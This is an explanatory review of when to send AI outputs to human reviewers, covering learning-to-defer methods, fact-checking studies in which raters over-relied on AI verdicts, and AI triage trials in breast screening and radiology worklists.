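A simple way to choose items for review is to send a person those on which the AI's confidence falls below a threshold, regardless of who the reviewer is. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces this rule to 1970. Newer methods, called learning to defer, also predict whether a person would judge the item correctly. But if one reviewer is better than the AI and all the other reviewers, most of these methods would send that reviewer every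 item.

Alves and colleagues' system, DeCCaF, limits how many cases each reviewer receives. One model estimates the chance that the AI is right about a case, and another estimates the chance that each reviewer is right. A planning program then assigns the whole batch of cases to minimize the expected loss from errors within those limits.

Assigning a whole batch of cases together can make a large difference to how many are judged correctly. Suppose a senior analyst has a 95% chance of judging case A correctly and a 90% chance on case B, while a junior analyst has chances of 90% and 60%. Each has time for one case. Giving the senior analyst case A, the one they are best at, leads to 1.55 correct verdicts on average, while giving them case B leads to 1.80.

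Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, and it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. An organisation can change the limits from day to day without retraining the models. The researchers also advise against training an AI to specialise in the cases it will keep, as some methods do, because it would have to decide the cases it handles worst when reviewers are away.

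Limits on the number of cases don't show what happens when deferred items pile up. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include the queue in the decision. Their rule is to defer an item if the AI's chance of being right is below

1 − M/c

where c is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the cost of adding one more item to the queue, including the delay it causes to later items. Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 minutes and a review takes 10. With an empty queue, the system should defer any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. If the queue is so long that another item would cause 30 minutes of extra waiting, M rises to 40 and the cut-off falls to 60%.

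In simulations on mathematical and medical questions, this rule had no advantage when the expert could finish each review before the next question arrived, but it became important when reviews took longer. The simulated expert was always right, so the simulations don't account for human error or the fatigue described earlier.

### Learning where review is needed

An organisation often doesn't know in advance how reliable an AI's confidence is. It can learn from reviewers' verdicts, but only about the items they see. If it wrongly concludes that answers with 80% confidence don't need review, the AI stops sending them to reviewers, and the organisation never gets the verdicts that would correct the mistake.

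Saketos and colleagues address this with a pessimistic estimate. Their system initially treats the AI as unreliable at every confidence level, and accepts answers at a given level only after enough reviews have shown that they are usually right. The method assumes that the AI's accuracy at each level stays the same. If the work changes, the system could keep accepting answers that are no longer reliable.

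Organisations may also want to know which kinds of work need the most checking. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide human labels among many tasks when the aim is to estimate an average for each one. If the difficulty of every task were known, the best number of labels would be proportional to

√(importance × difficulty / cost per label)

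Difficulty here means the variation in people's answers that the AI's predictions leave unexplained. In a 68-question survey, the hardest question was ten times as difficult as the easiest. If the two were equally important and took equal effort to label, the hardest should get about three times as many labels.

The method of Ye and colleagues learns the difficulties as labels come in. It needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an equal division to reach the same accuracy in a synthetic test, but at most 4.5% fewer in the real survey. The method can show which types of AI output are least reliable, but it doesn't decide whether a person should review a particular item. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) covers that decision with a method that learns what each person or model is good at and keeps each within a long-run capacity limit.

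A person may need to judge only part of an item. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the review of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as novelty and soundness. An AI rated all ten, and a selection rule chose which aspects needed a human rating. The rule favours aspects that matter most to the final score and whose human ratings are hardest to predict from the AI's. On about 3,400 conference papers, predictions of the final score were about as good with 20–30% of the human ratings as with all of them. The saving in time could be much smaller, because a reviewer may have to read the whole paper to judge even two aspects.

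### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

The study by Jain and colleagues is good evidence that deferral can work with real people. Three specially trained raters determined whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users was accurate. The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

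The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Online workers with no special training in fact-checking gave an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, and their majority verdict was correct 80.6% of the time. An appendix lists the workers' accuracy for the same round as 84.7%, still below the AI's.

But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the human majority was more accurate than the AI. It judged 71.3% of them correctly, compared with the AI's 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%. In a later round, raters could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. Their majority judged 84.5% of the 280 sentences correctly, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%.

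The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. A later group of unassisted raters reached a combined 90.3% at the same threshold. The gain therefore doesn't depend on the first group of raters, but both tests used the same sentences and AI confidence scores.

### Rater-hours per correct label

Jain and colleagues don't report how much reviewer time deferral saves, but it can be estimated from their figures. In the first round, raters completed 25.2 ratings an hour. At that rate, with 5.5 ratings per sentence, rating all 1,918 sentences would take about 419 hours, and rating only the 280 would take about 61. Without AI, people would therefore spend almost seven times as long and get a less accurate result.

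An AI working alone takes no rater time, so improving on it also takes the full 61 hours. Those hours produce about 30 more correct labels, or roughly one for every two hours. This might be reasonable for a test set that an organisation will use for years, but it is a lot of rater time for routine checks on harmless sentences.

The estimate of 61 hours may be too low, because sentences that are difficult for the AI probably take people longer to rate. In the later rounds that covered only low-confidence sentences, raters completed about 14 or 15 ratings an hour. At 14.2 an hour, the same work takes 108 hours, or 3.6 hours for each extra correct label. But most of those raters were also reading AI assistance, which slowed them down, so the true total for unassisted raters is probably between 61 and 108 hours.

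Most of the benefit may come from the first rating. In the second round, individual unassisted raters labeled 67.3% of the 280 sentences correctly. At the first round's speed, rating each sentence once would take 11 hours and produce about 19 more correct labels than the AI, or one every 35 minutes. The other 50 hours of rating would add about 11 more, or one every four and a half hours. These figures are rough and combine two rounds, but a team with few hours should consider using one rater per item.

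Evidence seems to be worth the extra reading time. At 14.8 ratings an hour, rating the 280 sentences with evidence would take about 104 hours, but that round produced about 67 more correct labels than the AI, or one extra correct label for about every hour and a half of rating. Some of those raters had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may account for part of this result.

### Why the AI's verdict misled raters

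On the items an AI passes on, its verdict is unusually likely to be wrong. A rater who simply copied the verdict on the 280 sentences would be right 60.5% of the time, and deferral would have gained nothing. Jain and colleagues compared ten ways of working, each with a different group of raters. Three of them show the problem:

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
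|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row. Showing the verdict helped a lot when it was correct and hurt even more when it was wrong. Quotations helped either way, perhaps because an AI can find the right source and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

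Raters over-relied on the AI even though the interface warned them that it could be wrong. A bonus for accuracy made raters slower but did not prevent over-reliance. Showing two opposing AI arguments avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy. Raters may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help. Search results without selected quotations took raters the most time and did not help either.

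Seeing an answer first can also affect a person's own research. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and gave them its answers. After researching the questions online, participants became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. In another experiment, arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy where the AI was wrong, but not overall. A team that uses deferral should probably hide the AI's verdict, at least until the reviewer has given their own.

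Even the benefit of seeing evidence faded with practice. In Jain and colleagues' last round, individual raters working without help judged about 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Seeing evidence no longer made a significant difference, and raters who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, were right only 70.0% of the time. Practised raters may have become able to find the relevant sources themselves, and some had also gained experience on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Trusting the verdict could also now lower their accuracy more, since the AI was still right only 60.5% of the time. An organisation that tests a form of assistance on new reviewers should therefore test it again after a few months.

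### Two broader tests

Rishub Jain, a joint first author of the DeepMind study, led two studies in 2026 that covered more kinds of task and found much less benefit. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used questions from nine sources, in areas such as expert science, long documents, fact-checking and deception detection. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and at least three people also answered it.

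On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best form of deferral reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions. The study was far too small to tell such a gain from chance. Deferral also had little room to improve on the AI, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

The AI's low confidence did not identify questions that people answered better than it did. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unassisted people were right 28.4% of the time. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy to 38.3%. Xu and colleagues found that this gain came mostly from people adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due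 to chance.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for tasks where deferral could help more, excluding those that AI models already did well. Their 3,957 items included AI agents that might be sabotaging their work, messages that might be deceptive and household tasks that a robot should perhaps refuse. Three people judged each item without help, three with one form of AI assistance and three with another.

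Without help, the human majority was right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. They often made different mistakes, so a perfect router, which chooses the right answer whenever either side has it, would reach 78.0%. No real router could achieve all of that 12.7-point gain over the AI alone, because some of it comes from lucky guesses that nobody could identify in advance. About half of the items had only two possible answers, and on those, even a coin toss would be right on half of the AI's errors.

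The routers that Shi and colleagues tested fell far short of this limit. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing of people with AI, routing was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better single source, whether human or AI. Even this figure overstates the routers' accuracy, because for each combination the researchers used the routing rule that had done best on the test items.

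Two routers produced gains that the average doesn't show. On the test items, they raised Sonnet's overall accuracy by 0.9 points when they combined it with unassisted people. But both use information from the raters' own answers, so people must judge every item before the router can choose. Such a router can improve the final labels, but it doesn't save any reviewer time.

A simpler router used only the AI's confidence and would have sent people just under 10% of the items. It raised Sonnet's accuracy by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. With three raters per item, that is about 41 human ratings per extra correct label, compared with 51 in the DeepMind study. If the gain is real, a rating was about equally useful in both studies, and part of the reason the DeepMind system improved more is that it sent people a larger share of its items.

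### Assistance that removed useful disagreement

People can correct an AI only when they disagree with it. Shi and colleagues tested two forms of assistance, and both made raters agree with the AI more often, including when it was wrong. In the first, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

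| Assistance | AI errors that people got right without help | AI errors that people got right with help | Change where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's possible answers | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall human accuracy changed by 2 points or less, so someone who looked only at that number would miss the loss of corrections. Offering alternatives didn't help much when the AI's preferred answer was wrong. In those cases, raters on the deception questions who chose a listed answer picked the correct alternative only 11% of the time. The smaller questions also left people little to do. Gemini had already answered 96% of one set of questions about culture.

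The study's records don't show whether raters were randomly assigned to the different forms of help, so some of these differences may reflect which raters received each form. The assistance may also have been worse than it needed to be because the assistants couldn't search the web, although the AI models in the comparison could on two sets of questions.

In an appendix comparing completion times, large increases in median time did not consistently come with better accuracy. Raters did worse with assistance in two examples, one where they took longer and one where they were generally faster. In the first, raters chose between two chatbot replies. Working alone, they took 27 to 80 seconds, and all three chose the reply that the original user had preferred. With Gemini's smaller questions, they took 57 to 347 seconds, and all three chose the other reply. In the second, three raters working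 alone took 22 to 50 seconds to recognise a deceptive message. Two of the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions missed the deception, and the two valid times in that group were 9 and 28 seconds. The researchers picked both examples because assistance had a large effect on them, so they aren't typical.

### Why the results differ

The two studies differ most clearly on the items where the AI was unsure. People beat the AI on these items by about 11 points in the DeepMind study, but did 9 points worse than it in the study by Xu and colleagues. Anyone with time and a search engine can check a factual sentence, whereas many of Xu and colleagues' questions would also be hard for non-experts. Experts might have done much better.

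Recchia and colleagues summarise similar evidence from a review of 106 experiments. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from the trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with an unreliable model beat both the model and unaided people. Their results suggest that participants did well partly because they already knew some answers that the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

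The quality of the confidence scores differed too. Jain and colleagues trained their AI for one task and used up to 50 answers to measure its confidence. Xu and colleagues found that confidence on deception questions separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Shi and colleagues found moderately useful confidence scores, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Rescaling the scores to improve their calibration did not necessarily make them better at identifying errors.

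The later studies also used stricter tests. They fitted their thresholds on one set of questions and measured accuracy on another, and Shi and colleagues applied the same rule to several kinds of task, even though an AI's confidence may mean different things on different tasks. When Sonnet's five answers to a question were split, people were right more often than Sonnet on cultural questions but less often on reasoning puzzles.

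Deferral therefore looks most promising for a single, stable type of work on which an organisation has already compared its own reviewers with the AI. Before letting the AI decide anything alone, the organisation could have people and the AI independently judge a few hundred items. This would show whether people do better than the AI when the AI's confidence is low.

### Confident errors that nobody sees

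Deferral does not correct errors the AI makes with high confidence. In the DeepMind study, the AI made about 236 errors, of which around 111 were among the 280 sentences it passed to people. The other 125 were among the 1,638 it kept, so even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. With evidence-assisted raters, about 168 errors remained, and in real use nobody would have checked three quarters of them.

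Raising the threshold sends more items to people, which helps only up to a point. Above about 74%, deferring to unassisted raters was no better than using the AI alone, because people replaced too many of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones on the additional items.

Confident errors may be especially common where oversight matters most. Shi and colleagues tested three routers on cases where people were right and the AI was wrong. One router relied on agreement between answers, and the other two were versions of a router that read only the question. On three sets of questions about deception, sabotage and unsafe actions, all three routers missed the same 59% of these cases. On the other five sets, all three missed the same 3% or 4%. For unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time in 39 cases that people would have corrected.

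Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. A separately trained confidence estimator may do somewhat better. A small Qwen model judging possible sabotage gave the same answer all five times on 62% of items. Agreement between answers had an ROC area of 0.56, barely better than guessing, while an estimator that also used the model's reasoning reached 0.67.

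A second AI model is another option and uses no reviewer time. But Sonnet's errors overlapped more with Gemini's than with people's. A perfect choice between the two models would have been right on 74.9% of the test items, compared with 78–79% for a perfect choice between either model and people. Sending people the items where two models disagree could reveal some confident errors, but would still miss those that both models make.

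Random audits of the answers the AI keeps can reveal the remaining errors, but they find individual errors slowly. In the DeepMind study, about one kept sentence in 13 was wrong, compared with two in five of those passed to people. Audits are more useful for measuring the error rate and correcting the threshold. They also need more accurate reviewers than deferral does. The ordinary raters were less accurate than the AI on its confident answers, so when they disagreed with it, they were more likely to be wrong than to have found an error.

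## Triage in radiology

In the fact-checking experiments, nobody looked at the answers the AI kept, so its confident errors went uncorrected. Most tests of triage in breast screening avoid this problem by having at least one person read every mammogram. The AI influences how many people read each one, or whether someone takes a second look.

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either sees something suspicious, radiologists usually discuss the case and decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. Screening researchers call this "recalling" her, but here recall still means the share of cancers caught. Double reading catches more cancers than single reading, but it roughly doubles the work. Because only about 5 to 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, most second readings confirm that the woman does not have it.

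AI can change double reading in several ways:

- The AI scores each mammogram, and only the high-risk ones get a second radiologist. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested this.
- The AI takes the place of one of the two radiologists, as in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD.
- Two radiologists still read everything, but the AI labels some mammograms as normal beforehand and raises an alert if a radiologist clears one that it rates as highly suspicious. Germany's PRAIM study used this design.
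- Two people read everything as usual, and senior colleagues then review any mammogram that only the AI considers suspicious. The UK's GEMINI study did this.

### MASAI: one reader for most women

The MASAI trial is the strongest evidence because it assigned women to groups at random. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compared 53,043 women in the AI group with 52,872 whose mammograms got standard double reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the images themselves.

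| | AI group | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

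Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. They called back 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, or about one extra callback per extra cancer. Even the encouraging early study of older CAD software had 19 extra callbacks per extra cancer. MASAI's radiologists were also willing to overrule the AI. They had instructions to call back women in roughly the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they called back only 38.9% of them.

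Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. MASAI's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The counts in the table, 82 and 93, come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The upper end is just inside the limit of 20% more that the researchers had set in advance, so the trial is good evidence that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but it doesn't establish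 that it is better.

The difference in recall is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but it is harder to interpret. Recall here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, or 338/420 with AI and 262/355 without. Because the groups were randomized and almost equal in size, they should have started with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Unless this difference is due to chance, the extra cancers would otherwise have come to light after the follow-up ended, or never. The AI's advantage is larger than it looks if the control group also had 420 cancers that mattered, since standard reading then caught only 62% of them, but smaller if many of the extra cancers were harmless.

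The types of cancer give some support to both readings. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer still confined to the milk ducts) did not increase. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 against 48) or of more aggressive types (43 against 59).

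MASAI can't separate the effects of triage, risk scores and marks, because the AI group got all three. Hernström and colleagues had intended the scores to make radiologists more alert with high-risk mammograms and slower to call women back after low-risk ones. The trial took place in one part of Sweden with one AI product and one make of mammography machine. Most of its 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, and radiologists with less practice might miss more when reading alone.

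### PRAIM: a normal label and a safety alert

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) studied a much larger group, 461,818 women at 12 German sites, but without random assignment. The AI labelled 56.7% of mammograms as normal before radiologists opened them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, an alert appeared only if the radiologist had judged the mammogram to be clear, so radiologists who had already spotted the problem spent no time on the alert.

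In the AI group, 3,959 mammograms qualified for an alert, but radiologists saw only 2,233 alerts. They accepted 1,077, which led to 541 callbacks and the detection of 204 cancers they would otherwise have missed, or one for every 11 alerts shown. With older computer-aided detection, even on an optimistic view, radiologists had to look at thousands of false marks for each extra cancer found.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The adjustment was needed because radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram. Some used the AI's viewer to read mammograms it had labelled normal, then switched to other software for the rest, which put more of the likely cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues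 adjusted for the AI's label and for the radiologists who read each mammogram, and several other methods gave similar results. Unmeasured differences could remain, and some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI.

PRAIM didn't reduce the number of readings, but the researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms labelled normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer callbacks and 56.7% fewer readings. Reading time would have fallen by only about 43%, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram labelled normal and 67 seconds on any other.

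Radiologists find very few cancers in those minutes. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms labelled normal and 1,659 among the other 105,848. At the average reading times, one reader would spend about 84 hours on "normal" mammograms for every cancer among them, compared with 71 minutes for the others. The "normal" group also produced 1,905 callbacks, or 95 for each cancer. A programme with too few radiologists could probably find more cancers by using that time elsewhere. But if nobody read these mammograms, the programme would miss those 20 cancers, and it would need random audits to notice if the AI's labels became less reliable.

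### GEMINI: an extra read by AI

GEMINI, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), is much smaller, but it measured how long the extra flags took to handle. It followed 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area in 2023. Two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The AI then flagged 1,345 mammograms that routine reading had cleared. Two or three senior readers reviewed these, called back 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine reading had found.

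Only 0.8% of the flags led to a cancer being found, but nearly two thirds of the reviews took no more than 30 seconds, and about 90% took no more than a minute. The reviews lasted about 12 hours in total, estimated from the midpoint of each recorded time band. With two or three people at each review, they took 24 to 35 hours of staff time, or two to three hours per extra cancer found. Routine first and second readings, at 30 to 60 seconds each, took about two and a half hours per cancer. Reviewing the flags was therefore about as good a use of readers' time as ordinary screening, despite the flags' very low precision. The callbacks took extra time, but the share that led to a cancer being found was also similar, at 20% against 21.9% for ordinary screening.

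The researchers also simulated other ways of using the AI. In their main design, the AI replaces the second reader when it and the first reader both consider a mammogram clear, and it also provides the extra read. This design would find 10.4% more cancers than routine reading, with 0.8% fewer callbacks. It would need 31% fewer readings if one person reviewed each extra flag, 25% fewer with two people and 19% fewer with three.

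A simulation can't show whether first readers would become more or less careful if they knew a second person would seldom check their work. The AI couldn't process about 10% of mammograms, so the gains would be smaller across a whole programme. The researchers don't yet have follow-up data on interval cancers.

### Why the workload saving is a choice

De Vries and colleagues compared 17 designs using the same AI and the same women. The number of readings ranged from 6% more than routine double reading to 44% fewer. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies, where reported reductions also varied, from 38% to 63%. They declined to average these figures because they regard the saving as "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology", set by the operator's choice of threshold.

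MASAI's rule is a simple example. If one radiologist reads every mammogram and a second reads a share d of them, the saving compared with double reading is

(1 − d) / 2

When 7.2% of exams get a second reader, the programme saves 46% of its first and second readings. MASAI's total saving was slightly smaller, probably because the total included consensus meetings. Giving the riskiest 30% of exams a second reader would save 35%, and doing so for the riskiest half would save 25%. Any programme can save 50% by dropping the second reader, with or without AI, so a workload saving means little without the number of cancers found at the same setting.

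The right threshold can also change. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a UK region where the AI would have called back 48.3% of women at the manufacturer's threshold. Local adjustment lowered the rate to 13.0%, but it roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines.

In the review, programmes called back 5% fewer women on average with AI, but the 95% interval runs from 19% fewer to 12% more. Callbacks fell by about 20% in a Danish programme and in a US practice, rose by 13% in a Spanish programme, and changed little in MASAI and PRAIM. These differences are too large to be due to chance, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular programme. Callbacks can also fall without fewer cancers being found. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while callbacks fell and reading work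 dropped by a third.

Ciurescu and colleagues think callbacks depend on the threshold and on how a programme settles disagreements, rather than on the algorithm. The six studies they combined can't establish this, because they also differed in country, product and design. GEMINI is better evidence because it compared designs using the same AI and the same women. Its designs ranged from 12% fewer callbacks to 12% more. Callbacks fall when the AI replaces a second reader who would have questioned mammograms the first reader had cleared, and they rise when the AI can question mammograms that both readers have cleared.

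MASAI was the only randomised trial in the review. The studies without random or paired comparisons found an average 22% increase in detection, but Ciurescu and colleagues warn that other changes over time, or the choices of radiologists who volunteered to use AI, could explain some of the increase. More trials are under way, including one of 150,000 women in Norway and one of 400,000 in the United States.

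### From readings to working hours

Halving the number of readings saves less radiologist time than it might seem. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimates the saving for Norway, where 16 breast centres screened about 247,000 women in 2024 and two radiologists read each mammogram. At one minute per reading, the readings took 6.5 person-years, so replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about 3.3.

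That is only 4.5% of the total work of Norway's breast radiologists. Reading screening mammograms takes only 9% of their time, because they also examine women with symptoms, attend consensus meetings and assess women called back after screening. These assessments alone take 6.2 person-years, almost as much as the reading, although only 3.2% of screened women need one.

A modest rise in callbacks could therefore cancel out the saving. Hovda and colleagues calculated that if the callback rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, assessments would take 10.8 person-years. That is an increase of 4.6 person-years, which is more than the 3.3 the AI would save.

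The break-even callback rate follows from two of their assumptions: replacing one reader saves 1 minute per woman screened, and each callback takes a radiologist 60 minutes. One extra callback for every 60 women screened therefore cancels the saving. That raises the callback rate by 1.67 percentage points, from 3.2% to a break-even rate of about 4.9%.

The assumption of one minute per reading probably overstates the saving. The measured average was 41 seconds and the median 25, after the researchers left out readings of more than 10 minutes. They rounded up to a minute to allow for work the software didn't record. At 41 seconds per reading, the AI would save only 2.2 person-years and the break-even rate would be about 4.3%. The 60 minutes per callback comes from the centres' schedules. If a callback took 30 minutes of a radiologist's time, the break-even rate would rise to about 6.5%.

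More consensus meetings would also reduce the saving. Hovda and colleagues allowed 5 minutes for each case and assumed that 2.5 radiologists attend on average, so each case takes 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time. If the share of mammograms that go to consensus rose from 7.2% to 10%, the extra discussions would take 1.2 person-years, more than a third of what the AI saves.

MASAI was far from the break-even point. The Engineer's *AI supported mammography identifies cancer and cuts workload for radiologists* gives an average speed of 50 readings an hour. At that speed, the 48,444 readings MASAI saved would have taken about 970 hours. By the Norwegian estimates, MASAI's 83 extra callbacks and 65 extra consensus meetings would use about 97 of those hours. The callback rate rose by only 0.15 percentage points, and most of the extra callbacks found a cancer. But a badly set threshold, like the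 manufacturer's in the UK region, could easily push a programme past the break-even point.

The Norwegian account also leaves out the work of installing the AI, testing it locally and monitoring it, some of which radiologists do. Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of AI in screening may be the extra cancers it helps find.

### Moving urgent scans up the queue

Other triage software only changes the order in which radiologists read scans, so that they read urgent ones sooner. They still have to read every scan, so total reading time doesn't fall. If flagged scans take as long to read on average as the rest, the average wait doesn't change either, because the time flagged patients save is added to other patients' waits.

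Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, modelled this at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such software. In their simplest version, scans arrive at random, one radiologist reads them, and a flagged scan interrupts the reading of an unflagged one. Let T be the average reading time, ρ the share of the radiologist's time that all the scans take up, and ρ₊ the share that flagged scans take up. The average waits are then

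- without triage: ρT / (1 − ρ)
- flagged scans: ρ₊T / (1 − ρ₊)
- unflagged scans: T / ((1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ)) − T

Flagged scans wait only for other flagged scans, so their wait doesn't depend on the rest of the queue. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reading takes 10 minutes, 10% of scans show the disease, and the software flags 90% of those. The waits in minutes are as follows:

| | Radiologist 50% busy, 10% of healthy scans flagged | 90% busy, 10% of healthy scans flagged | 90% busy, 50% of healthy scans flagged |
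|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan, without triage | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Flagged scans | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Unflagged scans | 12 | 109 | 185 |
| Scans with the disease, on average | 2 | 13 | 27 |

Triage saves the average patient with the disease 8 minutes when the radiologist is busy half the time and 77 minutes when the radiologist is busy 90% of the time. Thompson and colleagues also found that triage helps most in busy departments with few staff. False flags reduce the benefit because they join the same fast queue as the real ones. They do the most harm to patients whose disease the software misses. In the last column, these patients wait 185 minutes, about twice as long as they would without the software.

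The model assumes that radiologists stop reading their current scan as soon as a flagged one arrives. Many may prefer to finish the current scan first, which would make flagged scans wait longer. The researchers also modelled departments with two radiologists, and with emergency scans that always go first.

If radiologists never reach the end of the queue, reordering can raise recall at budget, because the scans left unread are the ones least likely to show a problem.

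### Faster reports, but not always faster treatment

Results from hospitals mostly fit the queueing logic. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes two studies of software that looks for bleeding on head CT scans. In one, the median time to a report fell from 512 to 19 minutes for scans that doctors had ordered as non-urgent but the AI flagged. In the other, the average time fell from 674 to 70 minutes for flagged outpatients, but only from 390 to 352 minutes for inpatients, and it did not fall significantly for emergency patients. Emergency scans are usually near the front of the queue already, so the software can't move them up much.

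Before-and-after results can be hard to attribute to the new reading order. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* cites a study by Davis and colleagues in which reports arrived 8 minutes sooner, but patients' stays became 46 minutes shorter. Faster reports alone seem unlikely to explain such a large drop in length of stay. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the hospital introduced triage and new report templates together, so the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of either.

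An earlier report helps a patient only if someone can act on it, as stroke teams often can. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes a hospital system where software that detects blocked brain arteries alerted the stroke team 22 minutes sooner, and treatment began 23 minutes sooner. The close match suggests that almost none of the time gained was lost later, though the comparison wasn't randomised.

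In a much larger randomised trial, faster reports made no difference to treatment. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested from five English hospital groups. The AI analysed X-rays every day but moved suspicious ones up the queue only on randomly chosen days.

| Median time from X-ray | Without priority | With priority |
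|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 73 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, and it may overstate the benefit. X-rays from both kinds of day probably waited in the same queues, so moving some up on priority days could have delayed X-rays from the other days.

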